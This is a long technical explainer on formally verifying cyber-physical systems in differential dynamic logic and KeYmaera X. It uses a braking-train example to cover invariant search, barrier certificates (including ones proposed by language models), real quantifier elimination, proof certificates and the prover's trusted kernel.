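No set of rules can prove every valid dL formula. Platzer derives this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which applies to any system that can define the natural numbers. A loop that repeatedly adds 1 defines them, and differential equations can define them without a loop because a sine wave crosses zero at evenly spaced times.

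Relative completeness is the strongest result one can hope for under this limit. Platzer proved it in 2008, and again in 2012 for a simpler set of axioms. Given all valid formulas of a smaller logic about differential equations, the rules of dL can derive every valid formula about hybrid systems. The rules can therefore handle any difficulty that comes from combining differential equations with tests, choices and loops. It also follows that every true safety claim has an invariant that dL can express.

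But the theorem assumes the facts about differential equations, and no algorithm can supply them all. The invariant it guarantees may also be a complicated formula that contains programs, rather than a simple inequality like d > v²/8. According to Platzer (2019), *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, this is the only thing that can go wrong in theory when the safety claim is true. In practice, the computations can also become too large.

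Platzer and Tan closed part of the gap by proving that the rules can prove or disprove any candidate invariant for polynomial differential equations, provided the candidate is a formula of real arithmetic. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) adds that an algorithm can find the proof, though someone still has to propose the candidate. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) presents an axiom for robust models, roughly those whose correctness survives small disturbances. The axiom could make proofs about the continuous part of such models complete and automatic in KeYmaera X.

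### What the prover does alone

Choosing J and G is the creative part of the train proof, and KeYmaera X can handle most of the rest. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) describes its automatic search, which decomposes programs using the axioms, tries loop invariants, applies several techniques for differential equations and passes the remaining arithmetic to quantifier elimination. If the user only unfolds the program, the prover stops at each loop and differential equation so that the user can guide the proof. It can prove the paper's example without guidance once the input file contains a loop invariant.

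The three premises of the loop rule take very different amounts of work. In an example in *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021), the first is a single arithmetic step and the third is trivial, so nearly all the effort goes into the second, which is to show that a cycle preserves the invariant. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues prove a rule that does the induction once for a class of envelopes with a fixed sampling period. Its two premises concern only the differential equation. From every state and action in the envelope, the system must remain safe throughout the cycle, and another action must be permitted at the end.

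Published figures on proof effort mostly count steps. One of the larger entries in *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) is a proof that a robot reaches its goal position. It takes 34 steps at the level of tactics, which are small programs that carry out proof techniques. The prover expands these into 8,159 elementary steps and checks them in about 2.2 seconds. These figures leave out the time people spent finding the proofs, which may be the larger part of the effort. Another proof in the same comparison required an insight from the user about the physical system.

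In *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X*, Bohrer (2022) reports that the automatic search solves many simpler problems alone, but that user effort varies greatly between proofs. Hellwig and colleagues still expect complicated systems to require substantial interactive work. The effort needed to verify the train is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to verify an aircraft.

### Reading a failed proof

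According to Kabra and colleagues, most first designs are wrong and need repairs before verification succeeds. A failed proof usually ends in an arithmetic goal that is false for some values, and a counterexample to that goal is often the best clue to the mistake.

Suppose an engineer assumes only v ≥ 0 and d > 0 at the start. The first premise of the loop rule then leaves this goal open:

```
v >= 0 and d > 0   →   d > v²/8
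```

A counterexample is d = 1 and v = 10, where the train starts too close to stop in time. The right side of the goal is the missing assumption. It can take several attempts to find all the missing assumptions in a model. Platzer considers the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its initial height, which is false if the ball starts by moving upwards. Ruling out an upward start is not enough, because a ball thrown downwards hard enough also bounces higher than it started.

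An error in the guard shows up in the acceleration branch of the proof. Suppose the engineer accounts for the distance covered during the half-second cycle but forgets that the train gains speed, and writes d > 0.5v + v²/8. The open goal is then false for d = 18 and v = 10. The guard permits acceleration because it requires only 17.5 m, but half a second later the train has 12.75 m left and needs 15.125 m to stop.

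However, a counterexample does not always describe a possible accident. With d > 0 as the invariant, the proof fails at d = 1 and v = 10, but a train that starts in a permitted state and obeys G never gets there, so the fault is in the invariant and the controller needs no change. Likewise, the differential invariant rule fails on the accelerating train because the proof needs the cut C first. Before changing the controller, an engineer should therefore check whether the train can reach the counterexample from a permitted start and whether it overruns from there.

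A guard that is too strict leaves no open goal in the proof. For example, the guard for the car at the stoplight in Platzer's 2012 survey has x − m instead of m − x, the distance to the light, apparently because of a misprint. The safety claim is still true, because a car in front of the light could then never accelerate. Only a diamond formula, like the earlier one about coming within a metre of the stopping point, would reveal an equivalent mistake in the train's guard.

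## Finding invariants automatically

A person had to supply the invariant J for the train proof, because none of dL's rules produces one. *Pegasus* (Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020) describes the automatic search for invariants as one of the greatest practical challenges in proofs of this kind, and in theory the only one. The program it presents, also called Pegasus, searches for invariants of differential equations and passes them to KeYmaera X.

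An invariant for a differential equation, like one for a loop, must contain every initial state and no unsafe state, and the motion must never leave it. The exact set of reachable states meets all three requirements, but it rarely has a simple description. Most methods therefore look for a larger set that a polynomial p can describe, such as all states with p > 0.

### Conserved quantities

The Lie derivative of a quantity is its rate of change along solutions of the differential equation. It equals the sum of the quantity's partial derivatives, each multiplied by the rate of change of its variable. For x² + y² under the earlier rotation x' = y and y' = −x, the Lie derivative is 2xy − 2yx = 0. At the point (3, 4), x² grows at a rate of 24 while y² shrinks at the same rate.

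A polynomial whose Lie derivative is zero everywhere is a conserved quantity, also known as a first integral. To find one, Pegasus writes down a polynomial with unknown coefficients and solves for them. For the braking train, with d' = −v and v' = −4, a template of degree 2 gives:

```
p   =  a0 + a1·d + a2·v + a3·d² + a4·d·v + a5·v²
p'  =  -4·a2 - (a1 + 8·a5)·v - 4·a4·d - 2·a3·d·v - a4·v²
```

The Lie derivative is zero everywhere only if each of its coefficients is zero, so a2, a3 and a4 must be 0 and a1 must be −8·a5. With a1 = 1 and a0 = 0, the method derives d − v²/8, the braking margin that J is based on, without being given a formula for braking distance.

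A conserved quantity keeps its initial value, so it always stays between its smallest and largest possible initial values. If the train is moving at 10 m/s when it starts braking, somewhere between 14 and 16 m from the stopping point, the margin stays between 1.5 and 3.5 m. The equations for the coefficients are linear, so this method needs the least computation of the general methods. It finds every conserved polynomial up to the chosen degree, but many systems have none except constants.

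### Darboux polynomials

One such system is x' = −x. Like the speed of the coasting train, a positive x shrinks towards 0 without reaching it, so x > 0 is an invariant. The differential invariant rule cannot prove this invariant, because the derivative −x is negative whenever x is positive.

A Darboux polynomial is a polynomial p whose Lie derivative satisfies p' = αp for some polynomial α, called the cofactor. For x' = −x, the polynomial x is a Darboux polynomial with cofactor −1. As p approaches 0, its rate of change approaches 0 in proportion, so p can never change sign. The conditions p > 0, p = 0 and p < 0 are therefore all invariants.

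The ghost variable argument that showed the coasting train's speed stays positive also proves this in general. If y' = −(α/2)y, the derivative of py² is αpy² − αpy² = 0, so py² keeps its value and p keeps its sign. The Darboux rule removes the need to invent a ghost variable.

Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, use a less obvious example:

```
x'  =  -y + x(1 - x² - y²)/4
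y'  =   x + y(1 - x² - y²)/4
```

All solutions except the one at the origin approach the unit circle. For p = 1 − x² − y², the rotation terms cancel and p' = −((x² + y²)/2)·p. So p is a Darboux polynomial, and a solution that starts inside the circle stays inside.

Darboux polynomials are harder to find than conserved quantities because p and α both have unknown coefficients, which the equation multiplies together. This makes the equations for the coefficients nonlinear, and Sogokon and colleagues found the direct approach impractical. Pegasus instead uses algorithms that Man published in 1993 for solving differential equations symbolically. In one example with two variables and terms of degree 4, the algorithms found three Darboux polynomials in under a second. No general method is known for determining whether a system has a Darboux polynomial.

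Several Darboux polynomials can combine into a new conserved quantity. Under x' = −x and y' = −2y, the cofactors of x and y are −1 and −2. Both variables shrink, but y/x² stays constant wherever x is not 0, because y shrinks at the same rate as x².

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function p that is at most 0 in all initial states and positive in all unsafe ones. Its Lie derivative p' only has to satisfy an inequality, not an exact equation. The original version requires p' ≤ 0, and a later one allows p' ≤ λp for a fixed number λ. Either condition prevents p from rising above 0.

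Suppose the train's brakes deliver some unknown rate b between 3 and 4 m/s², and the train starts braking with at least a metre to spare even at the weakest rate. The margin d − v²/8 is no longer conserved, but p = v²/6 + 1 − d is a barrier certificate. It is at most 0 at the start, at least 1 wherever d ≤ 0, and its derivative, v(1 − b/3), is never positive.

Tools find such functions by sum-of-squares optimisation. A sum of squares can't be negative, so rewriting x² − 2xy + 2y² as (x − y)² + y² proves that it is never negative. To show that a polynomial q is nonnegative wherever g ≥ 0, it is enough to write q as s₀ + s₁g, where s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares. Each of the three conditions on p becomes a problem of this form. If λ is fixed, a numerical solver can search for the coefficients of p and the sums of squares together, so Pegasus tries a range of values for λ and for the degrees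 of the polynomials.

The solver's answer is approximate, and the error can make a candidate invariant invalid. Sogokon and colleagues give an example that appears to enclose the motion when plotted over a small area, but a plot of a larger area shows states from which the system escapes. Pegasus therefore rounds the coefficients to exact fractions and checks the conditions again by quantifier elimination.

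### Templates and discrete abstraction

A more general method is to write a template, a whole formula with unknown coefficients, and use quantifier elimination to determine whether any values make it an invariant. Trying ever larger templates eventually finds an invariant if real arithmetic can express one. The obstacle is again that quantifier elimination takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables, and every coefficient counts as a variable. A template with one quadratic and one linear inequality in x and y has nine coefficients, and a single polynomial of degree 4 in four variables has 70.

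Discrete abstraction divides the state space into cells according to the signs of some chosen polynomials. Two polynomials give up to nine cells, since each can be negative, zero or positive. The tool then checks whether the system can move from each cell to each of its neighbours. The cells reachable from the initial states form an invariant. If a suitable invariant exists in real arithmetic, the polynomials that describe it produce an abstraction that contains it, so the hard part is choosing the polynomials. Pegasus tries those in the safety claim, the factors of the right-hand sides of the differential equation, and others. Ten polynomials give up to 59,049 cells, but this is one of the fastest methods when a few polynomials happen to be enough.

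### Checking a candidate and finding one

Whether a candidate is an invariant is decidable when polynomials describe both the candidate and the differential equation, and dL can then prove or disprove that it is one. An earlier algorithm, which Sogokon and colleagues credit to Liu, Zhan and Zhao, only returns yes or no. It examines higher Lie derivatives because the first does not show which way the system moves where it is zero. For polynomials, finitely many derivatives are enough. Platzer and Tan instead use dL's axioms to reduce the question to an equivalent formula of real arithmetic.

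Their reduction also works for equations with exponentials, sines and cosines, but the last step, deciding the resulting arithmetic, is then no longer guaranteed to give an answer, because arithmetic with trigonometric functions is undecidable. Individual cases can still be easy. For a pendulum with θ' = ω and ω' = −sin θ, the energy ω²/2 − cos θ is conserved because its derivative is −ω sin θ + ω sin θ = 0.

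Whether a given candidate is an invariant is a single question with a definite answer, but a search for an invariant has infinitely many candidates. When a search fails, the system may be unsafe, the invariant may need a larger template, or no polynomial may describe a suitable invariant. An engineer can't tell from the failure which of these is the case.

### How Pegasus combines the methods

KeYmaera X calls Pegasus when it cannot directly prove a claim about a differential equation. Pegasus runs its methods roughly in order from least to most computation. It adds each invariant it finds to the evolution domain, as a differential cut does, so later methods search a smaller region. In one benchmark problem, it first finds the Darboux polynomial x₁, which confines the motion to x₁ > 0. Within that region, x₂ > 0 is also an invariant, and a barrier certificate of degree 2 completes the proof.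 The final region has sharp corners, so no single barrier certificate of this kind could have described it.

Sogokon and colleagues tested Pegasus on 150 problems from the literature, of which 71 have two variables, 30 have three and 35 have between four and sixteen. The other 14 combine two smaller systems. Combining the methods solved 16 problems that no single method could solve, including seven of the 14 combined systems. Where several methods succeeded, conserved quantities and the heuristic abstractions were often fastest, followed by Darboux polynomials and then barrier certificates. Finding the invariant almost always took longer than checking it. The researchers had to choose the initial and safe states themselves for some problems, and they see a pressing need for a larger collection of problems.

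Pegasus also reports how it found each invariant, and KeYmaera X uses this as a hint for the proof. Several problems could not be checked without the hints. The hints do not have to be correct, because KeYmaera X still proves every candidate from its own axioms. A wrong guess fails this check and wastes only the time spent on it. Pegasus can therefore use floating-point solvers and unproven heuristics without risking the soundness of the final proof.

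### Guesses from neural networks and language models

The same division of labour allows guesses from machine learning. One approach represents the barrier certificate itself as a neural network. A learner trains the network on sampled states, and a verifier looks for a state where one of the certificate's conditions fails. The learner adds each counterexample to the training data and retrains the network until the verifier finds no more or time runs out.

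The verifier is the bottleneck. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) estimate that a simple grid check with 100 points along each axis needs 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. They propose checking the certificate during operation instead, and only in the region the system could reach in the next few moments. This takes much less computation, but it gives an early warning rather than a proof for all time. Someone still has to show that the fallback action is safe when the warning comes.

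Language models can propose a formula directly. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, collected 100 systems with one to eight variables, 68 of which also require a controller. A language model first receives a similar solved problem, if there is one, and proposes a certificate. The system tests it on 5,000 sampled points and then passes it to solvers that look for a counterexample symbolically. The model can use any counterexample to revise its proposal. For one system with four variables, it proposed

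```
x1' = -x1 + 4.5    x2' = x1 - x2 - 3    x3' = -0.5·x3    x4' = -0.3·x4

B  =  (x1 - 4.5)² + (x2 - 1.5)² + x3² + x4² - 25
```

This guess is easy to check by hand. With p = x1 − 4.5 and q = x2 − 1.5, the Lie derivative of B is −p² − q² − (p − q)² − x3² − 0.6·x4². It is negative everywhere except at the centre of the ball that B defines, so no solution can leave the ball.

This procedure solved 90 of the 100 systems with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 41 for a single prompt, and 46 with GPT-4o, compared with 17. The feedback and the examples therefore accounted for more than half of the successes with either model. The ten systems left unsolved with Claude have complicated dynamics, some with both trigonometric and exponential terms, and the solvers often ran out of time on such systems.

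Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, instead trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for this task. They generated 100,000 training examples by first choosing a polynomial B and then constructing a differential equation along whose solutions B never increases. The trained model outputs a candidate in one pass, and sum-of-squares optimisation checks it. With B fixed, the optimisation problem is convex even when λ is an unknown polynomial, whereas searching for both at once is NP-hard. The table compares the model's results on 1,000 test systems with those of PENBMI, a solver for the combined problem, and Fossil 2.0, which trains a neural certificate for each system.

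| Variables | Language model | PENBMI | Fossil 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 0.5 s | 54.8%, 1.3 s | 95.2%, 1.3 s |
| 3 | 61.6%, 1.1 s | 38.8%, 3.2 s | 73.9%, 4.1 s |
| 4 | 50.8%, 1.7 s | 24.8%, 38.3 s | 41.7%, 16.8 s |
| 5 | 50.0%, 4.0 s | 27.2%, 55.2 s | 24.3%, 35.0 s |
| all | 61.0%, 1.8 s | 36.4%, 24.5 s | 58.7%, 14.3 s |

The advantage with four and five variables is large, but Ren and Zhao generated the test systems by the same procedure as the training systems. Every test system therefore has a polynomial certificate of the kind the model was trained to produce. The dynamics of a real machine may not have such a certificate. Ren and Zhao give one example from the literature, a system with three variables, which the model solved.

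A wrong guess is harmless only if the check is exact, and both designs leave some doubt about that. Taheri and colleagues let their verifier replace functions such as sines with Taylor approximations where necessary. Unless the check also bounds the approximation error, it proves a claim about a slightly different system. Ren and Zhao rely on a numerical solver, whose rounding errors can make a false certificate appear valid. Passing the candidates to KeYmaera X, as Pegasus does, would remove this doubt for polynomial systems.

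### From one differential equation to a loop

All these results concern systems with a single law of motion. The invariant of a control loop must also hold through every branch of the controller, and the branches may have little in common. While the train brakes, d − v²/8 is conserved. While it accelerates at 2 m/s², the conserved quantity is d + v²/4, which does not help prove that the train stays short of the stopping point. A tool that analysed only the acceleration would have no basis for proposing J.

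Even checking a candidate is harder for a loop, because it can require a search for a new invariant for each differential equation in the loop. For the accelerating train, proving J without using the equation's solution required a second invariant, the cut C.

In a new design, the guard G is unknown too. It depends on the invariant J, and whether J works depends on which actions the guards permit. Kabra and colleagues derive both from a game between the controller and its environment instead of guessing them separately. Hellwig and colleagues compute invariant sets numerically as zonotopes, which are linear images of a cube.

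## Deciding the real arithmetic that proofs leave behind

Once someone has found J and G, the rules of dL reduce the safety claim to formulas about real numbers that no longer contain programs. For the accelerating train, this goal remains:

```
v >= 0 and d > 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8
   →   for all s from 0 to 0.5:   d - vs - s²  >  (v + 2s)²/8
```

In the 1930s Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every formula built from polynomials, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers over the real numbers. According to Davenport and England (2015), in *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning*, no tower of exponentials bounds the running time of his method, and Collins produced the first remotely practical one in 1975. The amount of computation required is still the practical limit.

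### Eliminating a quantifier by hand

Take the formula "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0". Completing the square turns the equation into (x + b/2)² = (b² − 4c)/4. As x varies, the left side takes every nonnegative value and no others, so a suitable x exists exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0. This condition is equivalent to the original formula and no longer mentions x. If x² has a coefficient a that may be zero, the result needs more cases, which Platzer, Quesel and Rümmer (2009), in *Real World Verification*, write as:

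```
(a ≠ 0 and b² - 4ac >= 0)   or   (a = 0 and (b = 0 → c = 0))
```

A condition holds for all s exactly when no s violates it, so negation turns a "for all" into a "there exists". In terms of the braking margin m = d − v²/8, the inequality in the train goal is m > 1.5vs + 1.5s², so a violation is an s between 0 and 0.5 with 1.5vs + 1.5s² ≥ m. As in the derivation of G, checking s = 0.5 is enough. The inequality there is m > 0.75v + 0.375, which is G in another form, so the goal is true.

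### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

That shortcut relied on noticing that 1.5vs + 1.5s² grows with s, but cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which Collins introduced, works without such observations. Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination*, call it the only complete algorithm in practical use. CAD divides the space of variables into finitely many cells, so that each polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign (negative, zero or positive) throughout a cell. Testing one sample point per cell then shows whether the formula holds throughout that cell.

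England (2024), in *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, uses the formula "for all x, x² + bx + 1 > 0" as an example. It also describes a train that brakes 2 m from the stopping point. After t seconds this train has 2 − vt + 2t² metres left, which is twice t² − (v/2)t + 1, so x is the time and b is −v/2. The method has four steps:

1. Projection computes a polynomial in b alone, the discriminant b² − 4, which is zero where the number of roots in x changes.
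2. Its zeros, −2 and 2, divide the b-axis into three intervals and two points.
3. Lifting divides the vertical line above each b at the roots of x² + bx + 1. There are two roots where b < −2 or b > 2, which gives five cells above each of these intervals. One root above each of the two points gives three cells, and the middle interval has no roots and one cell. The total is 17 cells.
4. Evaluation tests the samples. At b = −3 and x = 1 the polynomial is −1, so the formula fails for every b < −2, and it fails in the same way for b > 2. At b = −2 and b = 2 the polynomial is zero at its root. Above the middle interval, the only sample, b = 0 and x = 0, gives 1.

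The answer is −2 < b < 2. For the train this means a speed below 4 m/s, which agrees with the condition d > v²/8 at d = 2.

With more variables, projection repeats until only one variable is left. Each round computes a discriminant for each polynomial and a resultant for each pair, which is zero where the two share a root. The number of polynomials and their degrees can both roughly square in a round. If the number exactly squared, ten polynomials in five variables would become 100, then 10,000, then 10⁸, then 10¹⁶. The exponent doubles with each added variable, so the worst case is doubly exponential.

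Davenport and Heintz proved in 1988 that no algorithm can avoid this growth for all formulas. *Lecture notes on complexity of quantifier elimination over the reals* (2021) explains that even the answer may have to contain polynomials of enormous degree. This lower bound depends on how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate. The train goal has no alternation, since it only claims something for all d, v and s. For formulas with a bounded number of alternations, singly exponential time is enough in theory, according to *Pseudo-Complex Quantifier Elimination* (2026). But the usual form of CAD remains doubly exponential in the total number of variables, including those without a quantifier.

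Newer variants avoid part of this work. They pick a sample point, compute a cell around it in which the formula fails for the same reason, and take the next sample from outside the cells already found. The solvers Z3, Yices 2 and cvc5 use methods of this kind. The order in which a solver treats the variables also affects which problems it can solve. *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* (2024) reports tests in which one ordering solved 533 problems that another could not, while the second solved 122 that the first could not.

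### Virtual substitution

Virtual substitution is often faster, but its standard form can eliminate a variable only if that variable appears with degree at most two. The truth of a formula can change only at the roots of its polynomials, so testing finitely many values is enough. *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues, 2021) uses the roots of the polynomials in conditions with = or ≤, points just above the roots for conditions with < or ≠, and one point far to the left of all roots.

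For a violation of the train goal, the conditions are s ≥ 0, s ≤ 0.5 and 1.5vs + 1.5s² ≥ m. The point far to the left fails because s is negative there. The other candidates, for v ≥ 0, give:

| Test value of s | Violation if |
|---|---|
| 0 | m ≤ 0 |
| 0.5 | m ≤ 0.75v + 0.375 |
| larger root of 1.5s² + 1.5vs − m | 0 ≤ m ≤ 0.75v + 0.375 |
| smaller root | v = 0 and m = 0 |

The second row includes all the others, so the result is the same as before.

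The larger root is (−v + √(v² + 8m/3))/2. The resulting formula can't contain square roots, so the method replaces each condition on the root with an equivalent condition on polynomials. For example, A + B√c = 0 becomes "AB ≤ 0 and A² = B²c". This squaring can raise the degree of the remaining variables. Scharager and colleagues eliminate x from "x² = 2 and xy² + 2y + 1 = 0" and get 2y⁴ = (2y + 1)². The quadratic method can't eliminate y from this equation, so a tool must use CAD instead. Platzer reports that virtual substitution in the tool Redlog works up to degree 3.

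### What makes the goals hard

Sturm and Tiwari (2011), in *Verification and Synthesis Using Real Quantifier Elimination*, found that existing procedures failed on many of their benchmarks from control systems, and combined three software components to make progress. Symbolic parameters are one cause of such failures. The train goal has six variables instead of three when A, B and T replace numbers. The division in v²/(2B) also complicates the problem because a procedure for polynomials must first multiply by B, and the direction of the inequality then depends on the sign of B. High degrees rule out virtual substitution and make projection require more computation.

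Proofs also accumulate assumptions that a goal does not need. A KeYmaera X log in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) contains a temperature-limit goal with ten assumptions and ten variables. The conclusion repeats six of the assumptions, so dropping the other four would leave seven variables and no arithmetic. KeYmaera X still proved this goal in 16 milliseconds, but in a harder one the extra polynomials would enter every round of projection. Dropping assumptions is always sound, because a conclusion that follows from fewer assumptions also follows from more. If an engineer drops one that was needed, the goal becomes false, and the counterexample may be a state that the full assumptions exclude.

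Fixing parameters reduces the number of variables most directly, but the theorem then covers only one train, and a train with weaker brakes needs a new proof. Changing the units avoids some of this loss. If T is the unit of time and BT² the unit of length, both T and B become 1 and only the ratio A/B remains:

```
d  >  v + A/2 + (v + A)²/2        (A now stands for A/B)
```

Splitting a goal into cases replaces one large problem with several smaller ones, which helps when solving time grows faster than problem size. The invariant in the temperature proof contains an "or", and the proof uses a separate call to Z3 for each side. But extra cases take time. *A heuristic prover for real inequalities* (2014) tested the program Polya on 4,442 arithmetic problems from KeYmaera. Without case splitting, Polya solved 4,252 of them in about six minutes. With splitting, it solved only 15 more and took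 about ten minutes. The 96% success rate is also good evidence that most goals from such proofs are easy, and that the slow general methods matter for a small remainder.

Another remedy is to bound complicated terms by simpler ones. The train goal is to show that 1.5vs + 1.5s² stays below m. Since s is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 0.75v and the second is at most 0.375. Under the guard, m exceeds the sum of these bounds. Proving each bound is a small problem that does not involve d. A bound that is too loose makes the new goal false even though the original was true.

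Interval arithmetic automates such bounds by calculating with ranges instead of numbers. For speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, it shows that acceleration uses up at most 7.875 m of the margin. The calculation takes almost no time, but the resulting bound requires 7.875 m even for a train at 1 m/s, which needs only 1.125 m. Dividing the speed range into smaller pieces reduces the excess but never removes it, so the method can't prove a guard that leaves no slack, such as G. The solver dReal also tolerates a small error δ, but it handles functions such as sines. According to *LLM2Cert* (2026), dReal's result is a proof if it finds no counterexample, but a counterexample it reports may satisfy only a slightly weakened version of the problem. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) adds a related technique to KeYmaera X, with an automatic tactic for the arithmetic of Taylor models, which are polynomials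 with an interval for the error.

Trying a second solver can also help. *HHLPy* (2022) reports that Z3 dealt better with complicated combinations of "and" and "or", while Wolfram Engine, the software behind Mathematica, dealt better with expressions that contain many decimals. The paper's verifier proved 103 of 141 nonlinear problems from the KeYmaera X benchmarks, and KeYmaera X proved 95 when both had annotated invariants. These figures count whole proofs, so they only partly reflect the arithmetic. For quantified arithmetic in general, Nalbach and Ábrahám consider the available benchmarks too uniform to show which algorithm is best.

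### Answers that can be checked

KeYmaera X sends its arithmetic to Mathematica, Wolfram Engine or Z3, and normally accepts the answer without a proof. A bug in one of these programs could therefore make a false safety theorem look proved. Scharager and colleagues looked for such bugs by giving several tools both a formula and its negation. An older version of Redlog gave contradictory answers on 96 problems, and SMT-RAT did so on 41 because one of its modes silently ignored quantifiers. Z3 and Wolfram Engine gave none. This is reassuring for KeYmaera X, but it is weak evidence about problems unlike those tested.

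A certificate removes the need to trust the solver. For the train goal, one equation is enough:

```
m - 1.5vs - 1.5s²  =  (m - 0.75v - 0.375)
                      + 1.5·v·(0.5 - s)
                      + 1.5·(0.5 + s)·(0.5 - s)
```

The guard makes the first term on the right positive, and the other two are never negative because v ≥ 0 and s lies between 0 and 0.5. The left side is therefore positive, as claimed. Anyone can check the equation by multiplying out the brackets, regardless of how it was found.

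The Positivstellensatz, published by Stengle in 1974, guarantees that a certificate of this general kind always exists. If a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, then some combination of them, with sums of squares as additional factors, is an identity that contradicts the existence of a solution. A universal claim is proved by applying this to its assumptions together with the negated conclusion. Finding the combination is the hard part. The known bounds on its degree are at least triply exponential, so programs try one degree after another, using the same kind of numerical optimisation and rounding that Pegasus uses for barrier certificates.

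Platzer, Quesel and Rümmer compared certificate methods with quantifier elimination on 97 problems, some of them from hybrid systems. Two of the certificate methods together solved 84, but the best quantifier elimination tools were faster. Ten years later, Platzer still described certificates as practical only for problems of medium complexity. One compromise is to search for a proof with a fast, unverified tool and then recheck only the arithmetic that the finished proof uses.

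Getting certificates out of existing solvers is difficult. *Machine-Checked Certificates for the Geometric Half of the Minimum Kochen-Specker Bound* (2026), which concerns a problem from quantum theory, notes that nobody can reconstruct a run of Z3's nonlinear procedure as a checkable proof, and uses sum-of-squares certificates instead. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) extends Z3 to write certificates, with a rule for the signs of products. If Z3 cannot justify a step, it leaves a marked gap that always fails the check. The checker accepts only the kinds of formulas that the program verifier Verus produces, so it may not accept goals from hybrid systems.

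The alternative is to verify the decision procedure itself once and for all. Scharager and colleagues did this for virtual substitution in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, with about 23,000 lines of definitions and proofs. On 378 benchmark problems with a limit of 30 seconds each, the methods compared as follows:

| Procedure | Verified | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Scharager and colleagues | yes | 304 |
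| Wolfram Engine, virtual substitution only | no | 322 |
| SMT-RAT, quantifier elimination | no | 191 |

Tools that could fall back on general methods solved almost all the problems. The verified program therefore comes close to an unverified implementation of the same method, and it mainly lacks a fallback for higher degrees.

Verified general methods exist but are slow. In *A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm*, Cordwell, Tan and Platzer (2021) verified a procedure for formulas with a single variable. It finds every combination of signs that a set of polynomials can take. In *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL*, Kosaian, Tan and Platzer (2022) extended the approach to any number of variables. Their algorithm considers even impossible cases, such as y² < 0, and given its speed, they regard it as mainly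 a theoretical contribution. At the time, nobody had fully verified CAD for more than one variable.

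## What has to be trusted in a KeYmaera X proof

A proof that the train is safe involves more software than an arithmetic solver. KeYmaera X also contains a parser, many search procedures, a scheduler that runs several of them in parallel, and a web interface. If a bug in any of these parts of KeYmaera X could make a false claim look proved, someone would have to check them all, and do so again after every change. In *KeYmaera X*, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) present a design that limits this risk to a much smaller program.

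### Only the kernel can create theorems

KeYmaera X follows the LCF approach, named after a prover from the 1970s. A small part of the software, the kernel, contains the axioms and inference rules, and only the kernel can create a theorem. KeYmaera X represents each proved fact as a data object called a proof certificate, which records that a conclusion follows from a list of premises. A conclusion with no premises left is a theorem. The rest of the prover can read certificates but can't construct or change them, so every proof step has to go through a kernel rule.

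Suppose a bug makes a search procedure skip the train's acceleration branch. The choice axiom turns the claim about the controller into two claims joined by "and", and the kernel's rule for "and" produces a certificate with two premises, one for acceleration and one for braking. The procedure proves the braking premise and reports success. But the certificate still lists the acceleration premise, so the bug wastes the user's time but does not produce a theorem that the guard is safe.

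This protection covers code that nobody has reviewed. Users can write their own tactics in Scala, the language KeYmaera X is written in, and Fulton and colleagues consider it intractable to check every new search algorithm for correctness. The protection does not cover mistakes in the kernel itself, so the kernel has to be small enough to inspect. The table gives the kernel's size in 2015 and the sizes that Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues reported for other tools in 2017.

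| Software | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X, kernel | about 1,700 |
| KeYmaera X, parser and printer | about 1,700 |
| Isabelle, core | 8,913 |
| Coq, kernel | 16,538 |
| SpaceEx, soundness-critical core | about 100,000 |

The KeYmaera X website now lists the kernel at 2,000 lines. Fulton and colleagues give no figure for its predecessor, KeYmaera, but they call its architecture monolithic and say this raises concerns, including about soundness. Line counts are only a rough guide to trustworthiness because the tools do different jobs. The KeYmaera X count, for example, excludes the external solvers that decide its arithmetic.

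### Why earlier provers needed more trusted code

Logicians usually state axioms as schemata, which are patterns with a side condition. One dL schema is φ → [α]φ, where φ is any formula and α is any program that changes no variable φ depends on. This pattern stands for infinitely many formulas, and the side condition excludes the false ones. A prover built on schemata needs code that recognises each pattern and enforces its side condition.

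Some side conditions are complicated. For example, the schema that replaces a differential equation with its solution requires that the proposed function solves the equation and starts from the current values, and that the new variable for elapsed time appears nowhere else. The train's plant already has a clock called t. If the prover also used t for the elapsed time, the same name would stand for two different quantities, and the resulting claim could be false.

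KeYmaera implemented many rules of this kind, each with its own restrictions on which variables a program may read or write. In *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Platzer (2016) calls this implementation nontrivial and inflexible. An error in checking any of these restrictions could have made the whole prover unsound.

### Uniform substitution

KeYmaera X instead uses uniform substitution, a rule from Alonzo Church's work on first-order logic. Platzer (2015), in *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, adapted it to hybrid programs. Each axiom is now a single formula with placeholder symbols, such as

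```
p  →  [a]p
```

Here p stands for a condition and a stands for any program, not for the train's acceleration. The kernel stores 49 axioms in this form, and one substitution algorithm produces every instance of them used in a proof.

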